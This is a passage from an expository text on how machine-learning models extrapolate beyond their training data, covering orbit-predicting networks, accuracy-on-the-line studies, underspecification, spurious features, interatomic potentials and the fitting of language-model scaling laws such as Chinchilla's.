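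They therefore trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates. With these inputs, small errors grew as the network used its own predictions to make further ones, until the predicted orbit took the planet into the Sun or far away from it. Adding random noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. To see what it had learned, they tried to reproduce the true force and the dimensions of the ellipse as weighted sums of the network's internal signals.

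| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Two positions lead to forces because of how acceleration works. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to the Sun and a its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it. A network with only two positions has to work out the bend from the current position, and by Newton's law the bend is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, a network can determine the ellipse and follow it instead.

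The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's.

Limiting the network to two positions is a strong structural assumption, although Liu and colleagues describe their changes as minimal. They chose the limit because Newton's law has this form. Their simulations used a single star of fixed mass, so the network could not have learned how force depends on mass. They speculate that a network using Newton's description would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

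Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the original experiment and blame the test instead, arguing that fine-tuning erased what the network had learned. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of one mass, while the original training data covered a range. They estimated the force using a weighted sum of the unchanged network's internal signals, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on 50 test sets outside the training range. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Symbolic regression on the unchanged network's estimates gave a formula with a 1/r² term.

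This shows that the original test understated what the network contained, but not that the network had found Newton's law. The readout was still off by 24.5% on average, and its formula added other terms to 1/r² instead of multiplying by the masses. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to read from by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which makes the score look better than it should. And even if someone can read a quantity from a network's signals, the network may not use it to make predictions.

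Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars that none of the networks had learned to predict well, a readout of the gas's energy from the unchanged network was off by about 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

An earlier paper, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), recovered the law itself by building more of the physics into the network. One component of the network represents the force between two bodies. The researchers trained the network on 30 years of real positions of the Sun, planets and large moons, then applied symbolic regression to that component alone. This produced Newton's law, and the method also estimated the masses. The network's design already assumed that forces between pairs of bodies cause the motion,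 so the network only had to learn what the force depends on.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried adding smaller amounts of physics to a transformer that predicts orbits. In one version, the network also had to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, during training. This lowered the average squared error in position over 128 predicted steps from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU across five training runs. Training on a quantity that isn't constant gave worse results on average but still did better in two of the five head-to-head comparisons, so the benefit varied a good deal between runs.

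The predicted forces improved only partly. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 25 force values per orbit and compared the directions of its outputs with the true directions. The average cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.337 for the plain network to 0.544 for the best version. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, so the predicted forces still often pointed well away from the star.

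The best version for forces used positions relative to the star, and its training included a term for how the internal signals for each planet change from one step to the next. Its error on ordinary test orbits was 0.140 square AU, while a version with built-in geometry for pairs of bodies had the lowest error, 0.063. But the version with the extra training term did best on strongly elongated orbits and on forecasts of 400 steps.

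## Many trained models compared on familiar and unfamiliar data

The orbit experiments compared too few networks to show whether lower error on familiar data usually goes with lower error on unfamiliar data. Other researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of models for the same task and scored each one on both kinds of data. Models that scored better on familiar data usually scored better on unfamiliar data too, but there are large exceptions.

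Most of this work concerns classification, in which a model chooses one of several labels, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. The score is accuracy, the share of right answers. "Familiar" data are a random sample from the same source as the training data, held out of training. Researchers compare models on these data instead of on the fitting loss because large networks often label every training example correctly, which leaves no difference in training accuracy to compare.

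### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. Many learned to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. One set of unfamiliar data was CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had collected later by closely following the original procedure. Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The models did worse on the unfamiliar pictures, but by an amount that could be predicted from their accuracy on the familiar ones.

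The line is straight on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose model A has 84.1% accuracy on familiar data, model B has 97.7%, and the move to unfamiliar data multiplies every probit by 0.7. A's probit drops from 1 to 0.7, which is an accuracy of 75.8%, and B's drops from 2 to 1.4, which is 91.9%. B's lead grows from 13.6 to 16.1 points. A third model with a probit of 3 on familiar data would lead B by 2.1 points there and by 6.3 on unfamiliar data. Plotting the three models' accuracies directly gives a curve, while plotting their probits gives a straight line with slope 0.7.

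The table gives R² for the straight-line fit on the probit scale, where 1 means that every model is exactly on the line.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | A later re-collection | 219 | 0.996 |
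| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

For CIFAR-10 and several of the other data sets, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Even models trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 fell on the same line.

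### What makes the line straight, and what breaks it

Miller and colleagues showed how such a line could arise in a simple mathematical model. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each input consists of d numbers, normally distributed around the centre yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ computes θ · x and chooses the class by its sign. Its accuracy is Φ(θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so its probit is θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖). On unfamiliar data the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The new probit is

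(α/γ) × old probit + (β/(γσ)) × (θ · Δ / ‖θ‖)

When d is large, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any weights chosen independently of it, so the last term shrinks like 1/√d. All linear classifiers then lie close to a line with slope α/γ, regardless of the training method.

The line disappears if the random variation changes shape. For example, two classifiers might each rely on one input. Classifier A's class centre is 2 units from the decision boundary, and its input has a standard deviation of 1. For classifier B, these values are 0.2 and 0.1. Both have a probit of 2 and an accuracy of 97.7%. If the unfamiliar data contain extra noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both inputs, A's accuracy falls to 96.3% and B's to 65.2%. Miller and colleagues found this effect in CIFAR-10, where R² was only 0.44 with noise of equal strength in every direction, compared with 0.93 when the noise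 had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

The clearest failure was on Camelyon17, where models have to detect tumours in breast tissue images from several hospitals. The unfamiliar images came from a hospital not in the training data and differed mainly in staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

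Pretraining on other data can also move a model off the line, as it did for the wildlife cameras. Networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the original CIFAR-10 pictures and the re-collected ones than the line predicted. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from training on the familiar data. They still did somewhat worse on the re-collected pictures, so those pictures also seem harder for these networks, though people do about equally well on both sets.

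### One hundred runs of the same recipe

The models on Miller and colleagues' lines varied widely in accuracy on familiar data. But a modeller often has to choose between models with nearly equal scores, and then the scores may barely help.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, using a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their accuracies on familiar pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

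McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of one sentence appear in the other. It fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%. For comparison, on a line with the slope of 0.7 used above, a 1.2-point difference on familiar data would correspond to about one point on unfamiliar data.

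Choosing the copy with the best score would not have helped much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on another sentence-pair task. On a separate test set from the same source, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average of all the runs by only 0.09 percentage points. Small differences between runs of one recipe were mostly luck, even on familiar data. (Runs of the larger version differed more, and there the validation scores were more informative.)

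McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies had nevertheless learned different things. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers grouped the copies by whether a path of low loss connects their weights, which gave almost the same groups as sorting them by their HANS results. The copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut were in separate low-loss regions, and chance differences in training determined which region a copy ended in. McCoy and colleagues suggested building stronger assumptions into the models and training them on more kinds of sentence.

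### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same score on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a model must rely on a misleading clue to get the best possible score on familiar data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. A network trained on such photographs scores best by using the ink, which won't be there when the network has to make the diagnosis itself. All well-trained models share the same defect in a structural conflict, whereas some models in an underspecified problem may work well on unfamiliar data, though we can't identify them from their held-out scores.

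To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same network with different random starts and measured how much the results varied. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on familiar ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the familiar pictures did not reliably predict its score on any of the distorted sets they compared. The variation between copies depended on the type of distortion, and for altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

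### When a better score goes with worse results

An input whose relation to the output changes between data sets is called a spurious feature. When models can use one, those that score best on familiar data can be the worst on unfamiliar data. Suppose y = x + ε, where x and ε are independent and each has a variance of 1. A second input is s = y + αη, where η is independent noise with a variance of 1, and α is 1 in the familiar data and 3 in the unfamiliar data. A model that predicts y from x alone has a mean squared error of 1 on both. With both inputs, the best prediction on familiar data is the average (x + s)/2, whose error is (1 + α²)/4. Adding s therefore lowers the error from 1 to 0.5 on familiar data but raises it from 1 to 2.5 on unfamiliar data.

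Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, proved a theorem of this kind for linear regression and looked for the same pattern in real data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every case, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one. The differences in familiar accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Familiar accuracy varied more among these classifiers, and the decline was clear. Among other classifiers, accuracy on the new hospital rose with familiar accuracy.

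Teney and colleagues also explained how earlier studies could have missed this decline. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the decline disappeared, because the remaining versions all had nearly the same familiar accuracy. A study that keeps only the models that score highest on familiar data can't find models that score lower there but higher on unfamiliar data. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five other data sets, but they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

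Wrong labels in the training data can cause the same reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had artificially linked the type of site to the region of the world. When they also corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the networks reproduced every label, networks with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. With correct labels, the relation was positive. It was weaker but still positive when the labels were noisy and the networks had not memorised all of them, for instance because training stopped early.

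A network can memorise a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Each detail gets a small weight, and on familiar data their effects mostly cancel. A shift that pushes many of them in a harmful direction at once adds the effects up. Sanyal and colleagues proved a bound for linear classifiers, which for a correctly classified point (in one of the two classes) can be written as

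Pr(wrong after the shift) ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = (kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the sizes of the smallest and largest weights on them. The shift moves these features against their weights by γ on average, with a spread of σ. C is the largest score the classifier gives to any point in the class. The bound applies when kτγ is at least C. If every weight is 0.01, γ is 0.2, and σ and C are both 1, the chance of an error is at least 28% with 600 irrelevant features and at least 99% with 1,000.

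Collecting more data from the same source doesn't solve this problem. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on unfamiliar data when some labels were wrong. Larger sets contain more wrong labels, and memorising them makes the model rely on more irrelevant features.

### Evidence from 2025

Newer work on language models supports a version of the line. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses instead of accuracies, using more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. They related a model's loss on one data set, L_x, to its loss on another, L_y, by the curve

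L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on a given body of text can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curve described most of the results well, although it was less accurate for models with a high loss, typically those early in training. It held even for a test on which a model never did better than guessing.

Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, hardly moved it, and model size had little or no effect on it. (Scaling laws describe how size affects the loss itself.) So two language models with similar losses will probably do about equally well on other tasks if they were trained on the same text, but similar losses are much weaker evidence of this if the training texts differed. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the positive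 relation as so well established that it removes the relation's effect before comparing tests on unfamiliar data with one another.

Two other papers from 2025 question what the line shows. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular tests don't contain the harmful changes they are meant to measure. If a misleading clue is equally useful in the training and test data, a model that relies on it will score well on both. On this view, the line partly reflects how researchers chose their tests.

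Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a model with higher average accuracy on unfamiliar data can be worse on some kinds of examples. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in an unfamiliar test set are unusual. Model A is right on 80% of the ordinary pictures and 60% of the unusual ones, which gives it 76% overall. Model B is right on 90% and 40%, which gives it 80% overall, even though it is much worse on the unusual pictures. Using their own search method, the researchers found groups of examples in widely used tests for which higher accuracy on familiar data did not predict higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. Any search for such examples will find some by chance, but the examples in these groups also had similar content, which suggests a common cause.

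### What carries over to regression

Most of these results concern classifiers, and the probit line doesn't carry over to regression. Regression error can grow without limit, unlike accuracy, which can't fall below zero. A classifier also only has to be on the right side of a boundary. The piecewise-linear network fitted to x² predicted 157.5 at x = 30, where the true value is 900, but that prediction would still have correctly classified y as greater than 50.

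The same causes of failure do occur in regression. The example with the spurious feature s was a regression, and so was the epidemic that D'Amour and colleagues simulated. They also built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so modellers usually group them and keep one from each group. The 1,000 models kept different variants but had similar errors on held-out data from British people, the population they were fitted to. Their errors varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two errors was only 0.135, so the British held-out error would have been almost useless for choosing a model for the other group.

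Networks that are equally accurate on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data even when the underlying law is linear. D'Amour and colleagues analysed wide networks with random first-layer weights, fitted to data from a linear law. They showed that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, could triple its error while hardly affecting another that was equally accurate on familiar data. Such a shift is a worst case, but it shows that low error on familiar data does little to limit error on shifted data.

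### Forces between atoms

Some of the best evidence on regression with neural networks comes from chemistry. A neural interatomic potential takes the positions of atoms and predicts their energy and the forces on them, which would otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. A simulation uses the forces to move the atoms slightly, then uses the network to predict the forces at the new positions, and repeats this for thousands of steps.

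Vita and Schwalbe-Koda (2023), in *Data Efficiency and Extrapolation Trends in Neural Network Interatomic Potentials*, compared neural network interatomic potentials on the organic molecule 3BPA. The training data came from simulations at 300 K, about room temperature, and the test data from 300, 600 and 1,200 K. At higher temperatures the atoms move further from their usual positions. For each published model, they measured how fast the force error rose with temperature and compared this with the logarithm of the error at 300 K. The models lay roughly on a straight line, despite very different designs. Two models pretrained on 8.9 million other molecular configurations extrapolated better than this trend would suggest, much as pretraining moved some image classifiers off their own trend line.

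The relation was much less useful among the most accurate models. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda trained variants of two leading designs, NequIP and MACE, that all had similar force errors at 300 K. When the hotter test data were included, the errors of variants that nearly matched at 300 K could differ by more than 10 meV/Å. They also found no clear relation between the error at 300 K and how long a simulation ran before the molecule behaved unphysically. One likely reason is that a single badly wrong force can ruin a simulation, while the average error mostly reflects ordinary positions.

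Errors on the high-temperature data predicted stability better, as expected from a form of boundary validation. But such data take a lot of computation to produce and often don't exist, so Vita and Schwalbe-Koda looked for a warning sign of instability using only the training data.

### The flatness of the loss

Their measure, called loss entropy, depends on how quickly the training loss rises when someone changes the network's weights a little. They moved the weights in 20 random directions and computed the average training loss ℓ(t) at each distance t from the trained network. The loss entropy is

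S = log Σ exp(−ℓ(t)/T)

where the sum runs over the distances tested and T is a loss that the modeller considers acceptable. Distances at which the loss is well below T each add nearly 1 to the sum, and distances at which it is far above T add almost nothing. In the example below, two networks have the same training loss at t = 0. All losses are in units of T.

| Network | t = −0.2 | t = −0.1 | t = 0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | S |
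|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sharp | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 0.05 |

Vita and Schwalbe-Koda computed the loss entropy for the energy and for the forces, then combined the two. They ran 30 simulations with each network at 1,600 K, hotter than any of the test data, for up to 6,000 steps. In most of their comparisons, networks with a higher loss entropy kept the simulation physical for longer. Averaging a MACE network's weights over the later part of training and changing how much the energy and force errors counted together raised its loss entropy and stability, but left its high-temperature force error about the same.

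There were exceptions. For two-layer NequIP networks trained with different optimisers, the high-temperature force error predicted stability better than loss entropy did. For MACE networks that differed in how they represent directions in space, loss entropy didn't follow the expected trend at all. Each comparison also involved only three or four networks, so the evidence for loss entropy is promising but not strong.

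In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to flatness. Different weights can produce the same function, and the flatness of the loss depends on which weights are used. For example, a network with one ReLU unit, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), and a single training point, x = 1 and y = 1, has loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² for positive w₁. The weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and the weights w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 both give zero loss and the same output for every x. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.01 for the first pair and to 1 for the second. The second network therefore looks a hundred times sharper, even though it extrapolates identically.

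Vita and Schwalbe-Koda dealt with this by making each random step proportional to the size of the weights it changes, a method called filter normalization. In the example, a 10% change in w₂ raises the loss to 0.01 for both networks. This removes the effect of simple rescaling, but not the effect of other ways to write the same function. For example, two parallel units with weights of 11 and −10 can replace a single weight of 1. A 10% change in the weight of 11 then alters the output by 1.1 times the input instead of 0.1. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda suspect that a related problem caused the failure on MACE, where the networks had different numbers of weights in some components. Loss entropy is therefore most credible for comparing networks of the same design, trained in similar ways.

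Loss entropy can help to predict extrapolation from training data alone. It ranks networks higher if they still fit well after small changes to their weights, and it works if such networks also tend to behave like real molecules. For another kind of law, it could rank the wrong network higher. This is consistent with the earlier limit on telling apart two laws that fit the training data equally well, because that limit applies to tests that must work whichever law is true.

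### Modest shifts and true extrapolation

Much of the evidence for the line comes from modest shifts. A newly collected photograph of a cat looks much like the earlier ones, so most of what a network has learned about cats still applies. Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. With a small shift, models that score better on familiar data also do better elsewhere. With a larger one, models with equal scores on familiar data may differ widely on unfamiliar data, or the relation may reverse. With an extreme shift, every model does badly. They describe this ordering as informal, and a modeller usually can't tell in advance which case a new task falls into.

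The molecular data at 600 and 1,200 K only partly test extrapolation, because the hotter simulations contain both familiar and new arrangements of atoms. The sine experiment tested true extrapolation, since the networks were evaluated entirely outside their training range, and the training loss did not help predict which network would fail.

In *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?*, Takashige, Suzumura and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the gap between two energy levels of a molecule, then tested it on molecules with larger gaps than any in the training data. The test outputs were therefore outside the training range, though the inputs may not have been. Chemists care about this kind of extrapolation because they often want a material with a more extreme property than any known one.

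The average error was 0.091 on molecules with gaps in the familiar range and 0.692 on those beyond it. The predictions rarely rose above a ceiling, however large the true gap was. Training lasted 80 passes through the data, but the lowest error beyond the range always came within the first ten. Pretraining on molecular structures, without their gaps, helped the network somewhat to rank the unfamiliar molecules by gap size, but it still couldn't predict the gaps themselves.

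## Scaling laws and trend lines for AI models

Training the largest AI models costs so much that a developer can usually afford to do it only once. Developers therefore train a series of small models and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results to predict how a much larger model will perform. The main use of a scaling law is extrapolation, since the large model is far outside the range of the small ones.

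A language model's loss is easy to confuse with the fitting loss. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. A scaling law predicts this loss, as the 1960 forecast predicted population. The fitting loss measures how far the scaling law's curve is from the losses of the small models. A low fitting loss means that the curve closely matches those losses, even if the language models themselves are bad.

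### The formula and its floor

The most widely used scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the language model's loss, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It isn't zero, because nobody can predict exactly how a text will continue, so it plays the part of a noise floor. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The modeller estimates all five constants, including E, from the small runs.

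Suppose there is so much training text that the last term is negligible, and let x be the number of parameters divided by 10 million. Two possible curves are L = 1.82 + 2x^(−0.3) and L = 1.69 + 2.127x^(−0.275).

| Parameters | Loss if E = 1.82 | Loss if E = 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.820 | 3.817 |
| 32 million | 3.236 | 3.240 |
| 100 million | 2.822 | 2.819 |
| 10 billion | 2.072 | 2.008 |

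Between 10 and 100 million parameters, the curves never differ by more than 0.004, because the one with the lower floor also falls more slowly. At 10 billion parameters, they differ by 0.064. If the losses of the small runs varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, then by the limit given earlier, any test would need at least about 150 runs to guarantee 95% accuracy in telling the two curves apart. The difference at 10 billion parameters matters to someone paying for the training, because if E is 1.82, reaching a loss of 2.008 takes about 26 billion parameters instead of 10 billion.

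### Kaplan's laws, Chinchilla and the refit

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that when text and training time were plentiful, loss followed a power law in model size, L = (N_c/N)^0.076, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Loss followed similar laws for the amount of text and for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

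The scaling laws fitted by Kaplan and colleagues have no floor, so they predict a loss of zero for an infinitely large model. The team saw no levelling off in their data but noted that the loss must eventually level off because text is partly unpredictable. Two of their laws also contradict each other at large scales. If compute is allocated as they recommend, the amount of text grows so slowly that the loss can fall only as C^(−0.03), where C is the compute, but their law for compute predicts that it falls as C^(−0.05). The two curves cross at around 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ operations (give or take a factor of ten), so at least one of the laws must fail by then. Within two years, DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with about 6 × 10²³ operations.

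The laws also implied how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 400 training runs in three ways and concluded instead that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. With a thousand times the compute, the two recommended model sizes differ almost fivefold.

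Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the weights at each step. Trainers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so a loss measured partway through a run was higher than if the run had been planned to stop there. This understated how well a model could do with less text. Most of their models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw the trend curve slightly at larger sizes. A closer fit to Kaplan and colleagues' data would not have corrected either problem.

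To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, trained with about the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. The test was outside the fitted range, but it compared only two large models.

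Hoffmann and colleagues' third method was to fit the five-constant formula, but their fit was faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
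| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the original constants and the refit both give a loss of 2.53. With 100 times as many parameters and tokens, the original gives 1.90 and the refit 1.96. The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters differs more. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it is about 70 tokens per parameter with the original constants and about 20 with the refit. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods also gave about 20, the ratio they used for Chinchilla.

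The fault was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made them so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early when estimating the uncertainty, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the published interval for one exponent was only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the fit look even worse.

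Here a lower fitting loss led to a better scaling law. Both fits used the same formula and largely the same data, so the comparison was only between constants. The results of the two other methods also supported the refit.

### The prediction of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of a scaling law. Shortly after the training of GPT-4 began, OpenAI predicted its final loss without using any results from the run itself. The prediction came from the curve

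L = aC^b + c

fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. The curve predicted the final loss accurately. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

This extrapolation was easier than most in other fields for several reasons. OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as the large one, and had designed that method to behave predictably at different sizes. The formula included a floor, c. Loss also changes slowly with compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, ten thousand times the compute lowers the loss by only 37%, and an error of 0.005 in the exponent would change the predicted loss by less than 5%. However, making up that difference would take about 2.5 times the compute, so a forecast can be accurate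 about the loss and still be far off about the compute needed to reach it.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some abilities "remain hard to predict".

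### Judging a scaling law by its extrapolation error

Six months before OpenAI published its report on GPT-4, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by how well they extrapolate, and stop reporting only the constants that fit best. Their main example was an image network that they trained on increasing numbers of photographs. They measured its error rate ε at classifying other photographs after seeing ten examples of each class, and fitted the curve

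ε = ε∞ + βx^c

where x is the number of training examples and ε∞ is the floor. They fitted it to results from up to 500 million examples and tested it between one and two billion. Curves with exponents c from −0.24 to −0.40 overlapped almost completely on the fitted data. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but the curve with −0.40 predicted the larger runs best. The two exponents have quite different meanings, since quadrupling the data removes 28% of the error above the floor with the first and 43% with the second.

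Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore compared formulas by boundary validation, fitting each to the smaller half of the training sizes and scoring it on the larger half. They also proposed a formula of their own,

(ε − ε∞) / (ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^c

where ε₀ is the error rate from guessing. Small models often do little better than guessing, improve quickly for a while, and only then follow a power law. A plain power law fitted across all three stages gets the last one wrong, while the new formula can bend to follow the earlier stages. With α = 0 it becomes the ordinary power law again.

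Some curves bend more than once, or go up before they come down. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, described them with power laws joined at smooth breaks. With a single break at x = d, the formula is

y = a + bx^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Well below d, the part of y above the floor a falls with exponent c₀, and well above d it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. In a comparison using Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' tests, this formula extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The next-best results were 14% and 10%.

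These results are impressive for such a flexible formula. Each break adds three constants, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that enough breaks let it fit any smooth curve. But they mostly tested breaks that had already begun to show in the fitted data. Suppose a break comes at ten times the size of the largest run, with f = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.3. Within the fitted range it changes the curve by less than one part in a million, so no realistic measurement could reveal it. At a hundred times the largest run, the break halves the part of y above the floor.

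Even when the trend has no break, curves that fit equally well can give very different estimates of the compute a large model will need. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed an artificial set of runs for which two curves both had fitting losses within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the training range, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real sets of runs, they looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned, and these differed by factors of 14 to 146.

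The standard procedure for fitting a scaling law starts from a grid of possible constants, improves each starting point step by step and keeps the best result, but it can miss a better one. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead divided the space of constants into boxes. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises every prediction. Two opposite corners of a box then give the lowest and highest predictions of any curve in it. If the data are too far outside that range, the program can discard the whole box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the check.

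This search showed that the standard procedure's fitting losses were between 2% and 180% above the minimum on the real data. A better search would therefore remove part of the disagreement there, but the artificial example shows that some can remain. The factors also look dramatic partly because scaling curves are so flat that a 5% error in loss took 2.5 times the compute to make up. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei cite evidence that the advice on tokens per parameter changes little under different analyses.

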